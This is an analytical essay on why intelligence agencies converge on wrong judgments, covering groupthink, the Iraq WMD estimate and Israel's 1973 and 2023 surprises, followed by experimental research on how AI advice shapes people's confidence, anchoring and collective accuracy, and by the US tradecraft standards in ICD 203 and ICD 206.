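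Suppose ten analysts all conclude that the foreign state in the missile example is not about to deploy. A secret ballot before their first meeting would help show whether pressure produced the agreement, because analysts with private doubts could say so. If the ballot is unanimous, someone could give the same reports to equally skilled analysts who normally cover another region. If these outsiders expect a deployment, the original ten probably shared a belief that the outsiders lack. If the outsiders agree with the ten, the reports are the more likely cause of the agreement. Investigators of real failures arrive too late to run such tests and have to infer the causes from documents and interviews.

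### What Janis meant by groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know how President Kennedy's talented advisers could have approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. In *Groupthink*, he described a close-knit group whose members want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. According to *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998), the theory holds that the danger is greatest when the group is highly cohesive, cut off from experts and careless in its search for information. The danger also grows when the leader pushes a favoured solution and the members, under heavy stress, see little hope of finding a better one.

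Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of the enemy. They put pressure on doubters, keep their own doubts quiet and mistake silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. Before the Bay of Pigs, the historian Arthur Schlesinger opposed the plan in a memo but raised only a few timid questions in meetings. Attorney General Robert Kennedy then took Schlesinger aside at a party and said the president had made up his mind.

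Janis predicted that such a group would decide badly in six ways. It would consider only a few options, wouldn't re-examine its first choice when new risks appeared, and wouldn't reconsider the options it had rejected. It would also seek little advice from experts, favour facts that supported its plan, and make no backup plan.

Janis thought that members of a cohesive group drop their doubts without meaning to, because they have absorbed the group's norms, and that fear of punishment plays little part. A secret ballot would therefore have to be held before the group formed a view.

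Groupthink theory is famous but has limited empirical support. Janis built it from case studies. Esser's *Alive and well after 25 years* reports that Janis contrasted the fiascos with two decisions that avoided groupthink, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. In the laboratory, groups discussed less when their leaders restricted discussion, but cohesion had little effect and few experiments produced worse decisions. In a 1989 passage quoted in The Psychologist, Janis required practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the expected defects, before the label could be applied.

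### The finding on Iraq and Jervis's objection

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence applied the term "groupthink" to the Iraq failure in 2004. It found a "collective presumption" across the agencies that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes. The signs it cited were a narrow range of alternatives, selective gathering of information, pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and collective rationalisation. These are only some of the symptoms Janis listed, and the committee did not show that the analysts formed a cohesive group.

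Its evidence for a shared belief is much stronger. Collectors were instructed to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, which presupposed that the weapons existed. Analysts and collectors assumed that informants who denied the programmes were lying or ignorant, and valued those who confirmed them. In late 2002, UN inspectors found no germ weapons work at a vaccine institute that the October estimate had named as a production site, and analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience. Nobody used the agencies' procedures for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocates.

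The estimate went from first draft to approval in eight days, while one begun in October 2006 took more than eight months. No outside experts read it. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council later said they would have been an "amen chorus", because nobody outside held a different view.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, calls the committee's groupthink finding "simply incorrect" if taken literally. Janis wrote about small, tightly knit groups, but much of the work on Iraq came from individuals in relative isolation or from large groups whose membership kept changing. Jervis accepts that the committee was using the word loosely, to mean general pressure to conform, and thinks that claim has some merit. But he points out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had the weapons, so American analysts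 did not need political pressure to reach that conclusion. American agencies also resisted strong pressure to connect Saddam Hussein with the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The comparison with foreign services is good evidence against pressure as the main cause. It is less decisive about whether the services agreed because they shared a belief or because they shared evidence. Jervis notes that other countries held different pieces of information and still reached the same general conclusion, which suggests a shared belief. But the Silberman-Robb Commission thought Western services seemed so unanimous partly because they shared so much intelligence.

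Jervis also argues that the conclusion was plausible given what the agencies knew. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had money and skilled technicians, and obstructed inspectors with no apparent reason other than to hide weapons. In fact, Iraqi scientists had failed to account for some anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. Jervis doubts that anyone would have believed such an explanation before the war, and asks whether the committee would have criticised the same methods if the weapons had turned up. In his view, better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it.

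That defence works better for the conclusion than for the way analysts treated contrary evidence. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and each inspection has a separate 10% chance of finding them if they exist. After one inspection finds nothing, the analyst should still be about 89% sure, so ignoring that result does little harm. After 20 such inspections, the analyst should be only about 52% sure. But an analyst who assumes that Iraqi concealment always works will stay at 90% however many inspections find nothing. Jervis similarly criticises analysts for treating Iraqi deception as a fact instead of a hypothesis, which made their belief almost impossible to disprove.

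### What happened to the dissents

The agencies did not all agree. The State Department's intelligence bureau judged that the evidence did not establish that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though it did not rule this out. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq's small drones were meant to spread germs. The Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts, rejected the CIA's view that the aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

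Jervis reports that the CIA's lead analyst, who had worked in the enrichment industry, decided what the tubes were for as soon as the agency had access to them. The CIA put that conclusion in the president's daily briefing before other agencies could study the material. It later tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst told the Senate committee. Outside contractors also examined the question, but they spent a single day on it and used only what the CIA gave them.

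The agencies had argued about the tubes since spring 2001, but Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, told the committee that he learned of the dispute only in September 2002, during the drafting of the estimate. Secretary of State Powell rejected the dissenting arguments of his own department's intelligence bureau.

The Energy Department rejected the tubes, the main evidence for a nuclear programme, but oddly still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding one. Jervis's interviews suggest that its analysts may have been relying on the reports about uranium from Africa, because a technical failure had kept them from receiving a CIA cable that discredited those reports. The CIA accepted the tubes as evidence but put little faith in the uranium reports. If Jervis is right, each agency reached the shared conclusion through evidence that the other discounted. Comparing their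 reasons would have weakened both judgements, but anyone who only counted agencies would have seen two that agreed.

Groupthink explains little of this, because the dissenters spoke up and the estimate recorded their views. The CIA's control over the tests and its access to the president did more to limit the dissenters' influence. But nobody in the agencies, including the dissenters, challenged the shared assumption by proposing that Saddam had ended his banned programmes.

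People who started from different beliefs read the same reports differently. The State Department's bureau doubted the Niger story largely because it thought Iraq would not risk a deal in which it was "bound to be caught". Terrorism specialists saw links between Iraq and al-Qaeda more readily than regional specialists did. Jervis attributes these differences to what each group already found plausible, not to more careful reading.

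### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), put much of the blame on two assumptions held by Israeli military intelligence, which became known as "the conception". Military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and cripple the Israeli air force on the ground, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

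In the days before the war, the research department of military intelligence received numerous warnings. It interpreted Egypt's build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise like earlier ones, and Syria's as defensive. An army assembling for a large exercise looks much like one assembling for an attack, so analysts who were sure that Egypt wasn't ready for war could believe it was only holding an exercise. Egypt encouraged that belief by using an exercise as cover. Even on 5 October, when their confidence had begun to weaken, analysts rated war as a "low probability". At about 4:30 the next morning, the director of military intelligence warned that war would start at 6 p.m., but it started at about 2 p.m.

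The Israeli case has more evidence of pressure than the Iraqi one. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that, according to declassified records of the inquiry, an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. The commission described the director, Eliyahu Zeira, as a man of great self-confidence and authority who readily acted as the final arbiter on intelligence matters. Other warnings had no effect. On 1 and 3 October, a lieutenant in Southern Command gave his superior papers on Egypt's war preparations, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Only military intelligence evaluated intelligence for the government, so ministers had no other assessment to compare with its own.

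Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, disputes much of the commission's account. Oren, an Israeli security columnist, traces the conception to Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser, who gave Israel genuine Egyptian documents and accounts of discussions. By his account, Israeli analysts learned Egypt's real thinking from a well-placed source rather than inventing the theory, but they missed that this thinking had changed. In early summer 1973, Egypt received Scud missiles, which could threaten Israeli cities in place of the aircraft it lacked. President Sadat could also decide to fight before he had everything he wanted. As with Curveball, a major judgment depended heavily on one source, but Marwan's information was true and went out of date.

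Oren also argues that Israel's leaders set aside the "low probability" estimate about 36 hours before the war but still didn't call up the reserves, because they believed the standing army could hold off an attack. Oren regards this faith in the army as the real groupthink. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) describes a similar theory that Israel's post-1967 borders were so secure that an attack would fail, and that its enemies would therefore not attempt a full-scale war. The commission, by contrast, thought the military planned poorly because it relied on Zeira's promise of ample warning. Both explanations could be true, since commanders who expect to win easily have less reason to question such a promise.

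### Israel in October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing nearly 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. The Israeli military published its main inquiries in February 2025. According to Euronews (2025), the inquiries found that the military had misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its strength, mainly because the military thought Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel. The German broadcaster DW reported that planners had expected a ground invasion from at most eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 routes.

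Israel had known about Hamas's plans for years. The domestic security agency, Shin Bet, learned of one as early as 2018 but did not consider it a realistic threat, according to its own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). Military intelligence had another, called Jericho Wall, by 2022. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in military intelligence's Unit 8200 emailed senior officers to warn that this was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings by saying, "It sounds imaginary to me," according to a paper by IDA, a US defence research institute.

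These officers had strong contrary evidence and dismissed it, which suggests a shared belief more than a lack of information. Two separate organisations made much the same judgment about similar plans, so a second assessment, which Israel had lacked in 1973, didn't help. The devil's advocate office that military intelligence had created after that war didn't help either. But the failure was also partly due to problems with the evidence. The military's inquiry found that Hamas used deception to reinforce the belief, and Israeli intelligence had become less familiar with Hamas's language, religion and culture, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that the head of the military had not even heard of Jericho Wall.

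Judging the lieutenant colonel fairly would require knowing how many equally alarming messages had come to nothing, because hindsight makes the sergeant's email look decisive. Jervis notes that if the September 2001 attackers had used trucks loaded with chemicals, critics would now be pointing to missed warnings about Arab students at truck-driving schools.

The explanation of the 2023 failure is still unsettled. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that in November 2025 a review panel rejected five of the military's 25 investigations, including the one on its mistaken conception of Hamas. According to The Jerusalem Post, the panel was criticized for not examining the 2018 and 2022 attack plans, and the military chief decided to set up another team to do so. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), published in July, reports that the team's head, Roni Numa, blamed reliance on technology.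 Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, also blames technology, along with groupthink and contempt for the enemy.

The government's role in the Israeli failure is the least examined. Ben-Zur (2026), in *Questions Remain About Leadership Failures in the Aftermath of Oct. 7*, asks whether the prime minister properly exercised his authority to oversee intelligence. According to Yonatan (2026), in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry in October 2026 because politicians could not agree on who should appoint its members.

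### Agreement without a close group

Two experiments show that people can converge on an answer without belonging to a cohesive group. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student president. One candidate was the best on the full information, and 83% of groups chose that candidate when every member had read all of it. In other groups, each member read only part of the information, selected so that the best candidate looked weaker than a rival, although the four members together had all of it. Only 18% of those groups chose the best candidate.

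Discussion could have corrected the mistake, but the members talked mostly about what they all already knew. Chance alone would produce some of this. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. The lone fact can therefore stay out of the discussion without anyone suppressing it. The students had little at stake, but analysts who each know a different part of a source's history face the same odds.

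The other experiment allowed no discussion. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions, such as how densely populated Switzerland is. The students estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Depending on the condition, they saw nothing of the others' answers between rounds, or the average, or every individual estimate. Students who saw other people's estimates gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but their collective estimate did not improve reliably.

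The psychologist Simon Farrell replied that individual estimates did become more accurate. Both findings can be true, because people who move towards the group's average correct their own large errors without adding new information to the average. Each student had a sensible reason to move, even without loyalty to a group or fear of a boss.

### Which causes an AI assistant could reproduce

Shared evidence is the easiest of the three causes for an assistant to reproduce. If it retrieves the same dozen reports for every analyst, nobody in the group can mention a fact that appears only in a thirteenth, whereas a fact known to a single student could at least have come up in discussion. An assistant that searched everyone's files might instead bring a lone officer's report to the whole group, or tell a military chief that a document like Jericho Wall exists. It would have helped less with the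 lieutenant colonel, who knew of the warnings and thought them imaginary.

An AI assistant could plausibly also spread a shared belief. If Israeli analysts in 1973 had asked one whether the Egyptian build-up was unusual, it might have listed the earlier exercises on the canal, an answer that would have been accurate and relevant but misleading. If every desk had received that answer, analysts who would otherwise have had different expectations of Egypt might have started with the same one. An agency could lose dissenting views this way, such as the State Department's doubts about Niger. The evidence for this risk is indirect because the tests of errors shared by AI models mostly used exam questions and similar tasks, not intelligence reports.

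Pressure to agree is harder for an assistant to reproduce. It can't reprimand anyone, and few analysts would withhold disagreement to protect their relationship with it. A junior analyst might find it easier to raise a doubt with an assistant than with a colonel. Managers could still create the pressure, for instance by requiring analysts to explain when they depart from the assistant's answer but not when they agree with it.

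## What AI advice does to people's own judgments

An assistant's advice can change an analyst's judgment without any pressure to agree. Suppose an analyst asks an assistant whether the foreign state in the missile example is about to deploy. The reply frames the question, perhaps as a choice between a deployment and an exercise, and gives an answer before the analyst has one. It may make further searching seem unnecessary, and it is fluent enough to seem reliable. If a second model gives the same answer, the analyst may look no further. Researchers have tested most of these effects, but mainly on people who aren't intelligence analysts.

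### Deciding whether there is an answer

One of an analyst's first judgments is whether the evidence supports any answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how AI affects that judgment in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong.

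In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. When the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does above many search results, the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%. In another experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

Financial incentives changed this only a little. Some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining. With AI available, they were right 17% of the time but declined only 2% of the time. At that accuracy, they lost about 6.6 cents per answer on average, so they would have done better to decline every question. In two later experiments, people who were reminded of the stakes before each question still declined only 7% to 8% of the time when they had AI.

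Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to such bad advice can't count as sensible delegation. But the participants didn't know the questions were chosen to make the model fail, and newer models answered many of them correctly. People who usually get good answers from an assistant may have deferred out of reasonable habit. The result still matters for intelligence work, where "we don't know" is often the right assessment.

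Framing also includes the choice of which explanations to consider, and these experiments did not test that.

### Anchoring on the first answer

People tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 people made eight numerical estimates after reading background information, and saw a suggested number either before or after the information. When the number came first, their estimates were on average 51% as far from it as the truth was. When it came last, they were 68% as far, so an early number had more influence. The numbers weren't AI advice, but an assistant's estimate may similarly have more influence on an analyst who hasn't yet read the reports.

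*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the pull of AI estimates on pathology experts, who first made their own estimates from tissue images. The usual measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. The experts' average was 0.51, so they moved about halfway. The AI's estimate had more influence when they were under time pressure.

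Moving halfway is reasonable if the adviser is about as good as the person being advised, but it can make a group's average less accurate if everyone uses the same adviser. In the earlier worked example, the ten analysts' errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.2. If each analyst moves halfway towards the estimate of an assistant that is as accurate as one analyst and makes unrelated errors, the variance of each analyst's error falls to 0.5, but the correlation between their errors rises to 0.6. The variance of their average rises from 0.28 to 0.32 (0.25 × 0.28 + 0.25 × 1), because the assistant now has half the weight in the group's estimate.

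In this example, the group would gain too if the assistant were somewhat better, with a variance below 0.84. Anchoring is therefore most harmful to a group on questions where the assistant is no better than the people consulting it.

### Searching less and trusting the reply

A good AI assistant can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations some received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people having less reason to stay attentive when the AI is usually right.

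Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They gave 1,372 people reasoning problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer correctly or wrongly. In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot were right about 46% of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People with access to it were right 71% of the time when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time.

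Such a chatbot helps an individual on average if it is right more than 37.5% of the time, because correct advice raises the person's accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowers it by 15. The effect on a group is more worrying. If nine such people voted and their remaining errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 91% of the time when the chatbot was right and 11% when it was wrong, so the vote would mostly repeat the chatbot's answer.

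People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its advice without scrutiny, and people who enjoyed thinking problems through were less likely to. Participants who were paid for accuracy and given immediate feedback were far more likely to override wrong advice, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). But wrong advice still made them less accurate, and intelligence analysts rarely get immediate feedback.

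Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. This may be because its prose is fluent and assured, which is a common explanation, or because people trust an AI's answer however it is worded. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues compared fluent wrong answers with clumsily worded ones, so their results don't separate the two explanations.

Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI advice. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of radiologists looking for cancer. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from around 80% to about 22% among inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists, while accuracy among very experienced ones fell to 45%.

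### When people keep their own answer

Other studies have found that people stick to their own judgments too often. *Beyond AI advice* pooled more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's initial judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time.

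Out of every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person in about 21 and wrongly disagreed in about 13. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the first group and 20% of the second, so they corrected about seven mistakes and made about three new ones. If they had always switched, they would have corrected 21 and made 13, for a net gain of eight instead of about four. Because they usually kept their own answers, they were somewhat less accurate, but most of their judgments stayed separate from the AI's.

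The 80% rejection rate covers people whose own judgment conflicted with the advice, while Shaw and Nave's 80% acceptance rate covers people who chose to open a chat, many of whom may not yet have had an answer. Forming a judgment before consulting the assistant may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and AI systems also differed, so we can't tell how much from this comparison.

### When several models agree

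In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested what happens when people get advice from more than one AI. They recruited 348 people, 260 of them for an experiment that varied the number of AIs. The participants predicted from short profiles whether Americans in the 1990s had earned more than $50,000 a year, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. Each participant made a first prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. Every AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

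With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% on the income task and from about 64% to 68% on the dating task, but did not change significantly on the reoffending task. Five advisers did no better than three.

Agreement among the AIs mattered more than their number. On the income task, participants who disagreed with a panel of three AIs switched to the panel's answer 84% of the time if it was unanimous and 44% of the time if it was split two to one. The table shows how often participants kept a correct first answer when most of the panel was wrong.

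| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI helped people hold on to a correct answer, but more dissent wasn't always better. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not improve accuracy on any task. In a test with another 88 people, Tsuchiya and Baba found that giving the AIs a more human-like manner did not increase conformity on average.

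Switching to a unanimous panel's answer can be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. But the advisers in this experiment were simple models built from the same 500 training cases, so their unanimous answers were probably less reliable than that, and the participants had no way to judge how much less. An analyst who consults three commercial models has a similar problem, because those models also share errors. The participants were recruited in Japan and may have known little about American incomes in the 1990s, which would have given them good reason to rely on the AIs. An analyst judging a familiar country might be less willing to switch.

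### Whether the group's answer suffers

Few experiments have measured how AI advice affects a whole group's accuracy. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people, recruited online, to make six numerical forecasts, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group used a version of GPT-4 instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Another used a version instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

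Schoenegger and colleagues found that advice from both versions of GPT-4 reduced individuals' errors, by 24% and 28%, with no consistent harm to the group's median forecast. This is good evidence that shared advice doesn't always make a crowd's forecasts worse.

However, the group result depends heavily on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many people may have confused with Bitcoin's price. The researchers repeated the analysis without it:

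| Assistant | Average individual error | Error based on medians |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4, good practice | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4, biased | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Individuals became more accurate with the biased assistant, but the median error nearly doubled. This is probably because the assistant prevented some wild guesses but also pulled users' forecasts upward, as its own were too high on all six questions. The good assistant improved both measures.

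The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it should be treated with caution. With the Bitcoin question included, the biased assistant's group had the lowest median error of the three. The method description is also not entirely clear about whether the last column scores the group's median forecast or the median of individuals' errors, and only the first would measure the crowd's accuracy. The pattern does fit earlier work, cited in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but harmed the wisdom of crowds.

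The evidence that AI makes people's output more alike is strongest for creative work. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), concludes that AI improves individuals' creative performance across several fields but makes their combined output less diverse. In an experiment with 293 writers, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were also more alike. Meincke and colleagues (2025) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced a less varied set of ideas than people who worked without it.

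These results may not carry over to questions with a right answer. Readers lose variety when a hundred stories are similar, even if each is good, but similar estimates of a missile force are an improvement if they are closer to the truth. The results are more relevant when analysts are listing possible explanations. If every analyst omits the possibility that the missile is a decoy, weighing the other explanations more carefully won't correct the omission.

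### Looking for AI's influence on Metaculus

The best test so far outside the laboratory found no effect. In the second study of *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. If forecasters were absorbing AI models' biases, the community's forecasts should have moved towards the models' answers.

They did move slightly in that direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But both the community and the models could have been moving towards the truth as evidence accumulated, so Spiro estimated

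change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − old forecast) + c × (models' forecast − old forecast).

Here, c is the share of the gap between the old forecast and the models' forecast that the community closed, apart from any general movement towards the truth. It was 2.3%, which was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval of −2.7% to 7.3% rules out a large shift but not a modest one. Spiro calculated that the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size and would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably. The spread of the community's forecasts across questions didn't change significantly either.

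The timing made an effect even less likely. For each question, Spiro used the first community forecast after 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters could have formed a habit of consulting it. The "models' forecast" also came from later models that nobody could have consulted at the time.

Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI. Their collective forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model in the study (0.161). Because the site combines forecasts using a median, a minority who copied an AI might not have changed the result. The finding is reassuring about skilled forecasters in early 2023, but it is weak evidence about less skilled users or today's assistants.

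In a third study, Spiro tested whether people's errors had come to vary across topics in the same way as the models' errors. Before ChatGPT, the two were correlated at 0.87 across five topics. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what copying would produce. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data, so consulting a model may confirm a bias the user already has.

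That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The later period had only 60 questions, eight of them about technology, and the change in correlation was not statistically significant. The models' pattern also seems to come mostly from the 199 earlier questions. On those questions, shared outcomes alone would make people's and models' errors look alike, as they did for pairs of models.

### Intelligence analysts

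Writers inside the intelligence agencies expect stronger effects than Spiro found. Besides the drift towards mainstream interpretations, Pfaff warns that analysts under time pressure or a heavy workload may accept AI text uncritically. Their role would then shift from interpreting the evidence to judging the AI's interpretation of it. Junior analysts might also lose some of the back-and-forth with mentors that teaches them to judge for themselves.

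Edmondson describes the pressure from digital platforms as a selection effect that favours some kinds of judgment over others. Over time, analysts might become less willing to withhold judgment when evidence is thin, even if nobody intends this.

Edmondson's essay, like Pfaff's, offers arguments rather than measurements. Evidence from other fields supports some of Pfaff's fears, since the pathologists gave AI more weight under time pressure. No comparable study has tested analysts for the drift towards mainstream interpretations. Edmondson's concern is harder to test because the effect would build up over months or years, while Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, for example, worked for about 50 minutes.

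Experiments on intelligence work itself are few and small. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 participants to do analysis with or without an AI tool. An experiment with 15 people in each group can reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation or more. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on AI for investigations using public information, found no paper that tested whether AI support led to better decisions.

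No published experiment appears to have compared working intelligence analysts on the same file, with and without a language model, and measured both their accuracy and how much their errors converged. Professional forecasters have been studied almost as little. Schoenegger and colleagues studied members of the public, and Spiro's data on experienced forecasters don't record who used AI.

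## What the tradecraft standards require and how reliably they can be scored

Experiments on intelligence analysts are scarce, but US agencies already grade their analysts' written work against a common set of standards, which are the obvious starting point for judging AI-assisted assessments. However, reviewers apply the standards to one assessment at a time, so they can't see when many assessments rely on the same sources or make the same errors. A single reviewer's scores are also unreliable.

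### From the 2004 reform act to ICD 203

After inquiries into the September 2001 attacks and the Iraq estimate, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. The act's main requirement for analysis, as quoted by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, is that the director's office make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is "timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all sources of available intelligence" and consistent with proper tradecraft.

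The act also requires the director to ensure that agencies regularly test finished assessments against rival analysis, a practice called competitive analysis, and that policymakers learn of differences in judgment. But it provides no way to establish that the rival analysts are independent of one another.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out its standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in 2007 and replaced that version in January 2015. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine tradecraft standards.

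| Tradecraft standard | What an assessment should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of an event and the analyst's confidence, with reasons |
| 3. Assumptions | Separate reported information from assumptions and judgments |
| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess plausible rival hypotheses |
| 5. Relevance | Address the reader's concerns and the implications |
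| 6. Argument | Lead with a clear message, support it and acknowledge significant contrary information |
| 7. Change | Compare judgments with earlier ones and report significant differences between agencies |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows, and state them precisely |
| 9. Visuals | Use charts, maps or images where they help |

The first standard covers a source's access, motives, possible bias and validation, as well as the age of the information and the risk of deception. The Iraq estimate's description of Curveball as "deemed credible" would fall well short of it.

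The second standard requires analysts to separate likelihood from confidence. In the missile example, an analyst might write that a deployment is "likely", and explain in another sentence that confidence is low because the judgment relies on one informant. The directive bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. It also defines probability terms numerically, so "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%.

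These bands help a reader of one assessment but make it harder to compare several. Two analysts who put the chance of a deployment at 57% and 78% will both write "likely", while two who put it at 54% and 56% will use different terms. Counting matching words would therefore overstate agreement in the first case and understate it in the second.

Britain has a similar scale, the probability yardstick, published by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment in the Cabinet Office. It leaves gaps between its bands to avoid false precision, and its "unlikely" covers only about 25% to 35%. British and American assessments can therefore use the same word for different probabilities.

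Under the fourth standard, analysts should tell the reader which signs would make each alternative more or less likely. For example, the arrival of fuel trucks might point to a deployment, while dummy warheads might point to an exercise. This matters most when uncertainty is high or when an improbable event would have severe consequences.

### One assessment at a time

ICD 203 requires analysis to be independent of politics, but it doesn't require two analysts or agencies to reach their judgments independently of each other. The closest it comes is the objectivity standard, under which analysts should be alert to the influence of existing positions.

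Suppose ten agencies each assess the missile question. Each draft could earn full marks for sources, uncertainty and alternatives by describing its sources honestly, using the right probability terms, and weighing an exercise and a bluff as alternatives. But if all ten analysts got their source reports and alternatives from the same assistant, they may all have failed to consider that the missile is a decoy. A reviewer who read one draft would notice a minor omission at most. Reading all ten might show that every agency had missed the same possibility.

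Only the seventh standard deals directly with other assessments, and it covers changes and disagreements. Agencies that agree don't have to explain why. This approach made sense when the main fear was that managers would suppress dissent, such as the State Department's objection to the uranium claim. The standard is less useful if an AI assistant prevents dissent from arising.

The directive requires ODNI to periodically review work from all the agencies, concentrating on regions or subjects it chooses each year. Its reviewers could compare every assessment on one country to see whether they rely on the same few reports or omit the same hypothesis. But the standards they apply describe the qualities of a single assessment, so reviewers can't use them to score patterns across assessments.

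### What analysts must disclose about sources

A companion directive, ICD 206 (ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), governs citations. The current version dates from 22 January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' index. It requires analysts to add an endnote wherever a judgment, an alternative or a confidence level depends on a source. The endnote should cite the most original source suitable for analysis. An analyst who learned of an informant's report from an assistant's summary should therefore cite the report.

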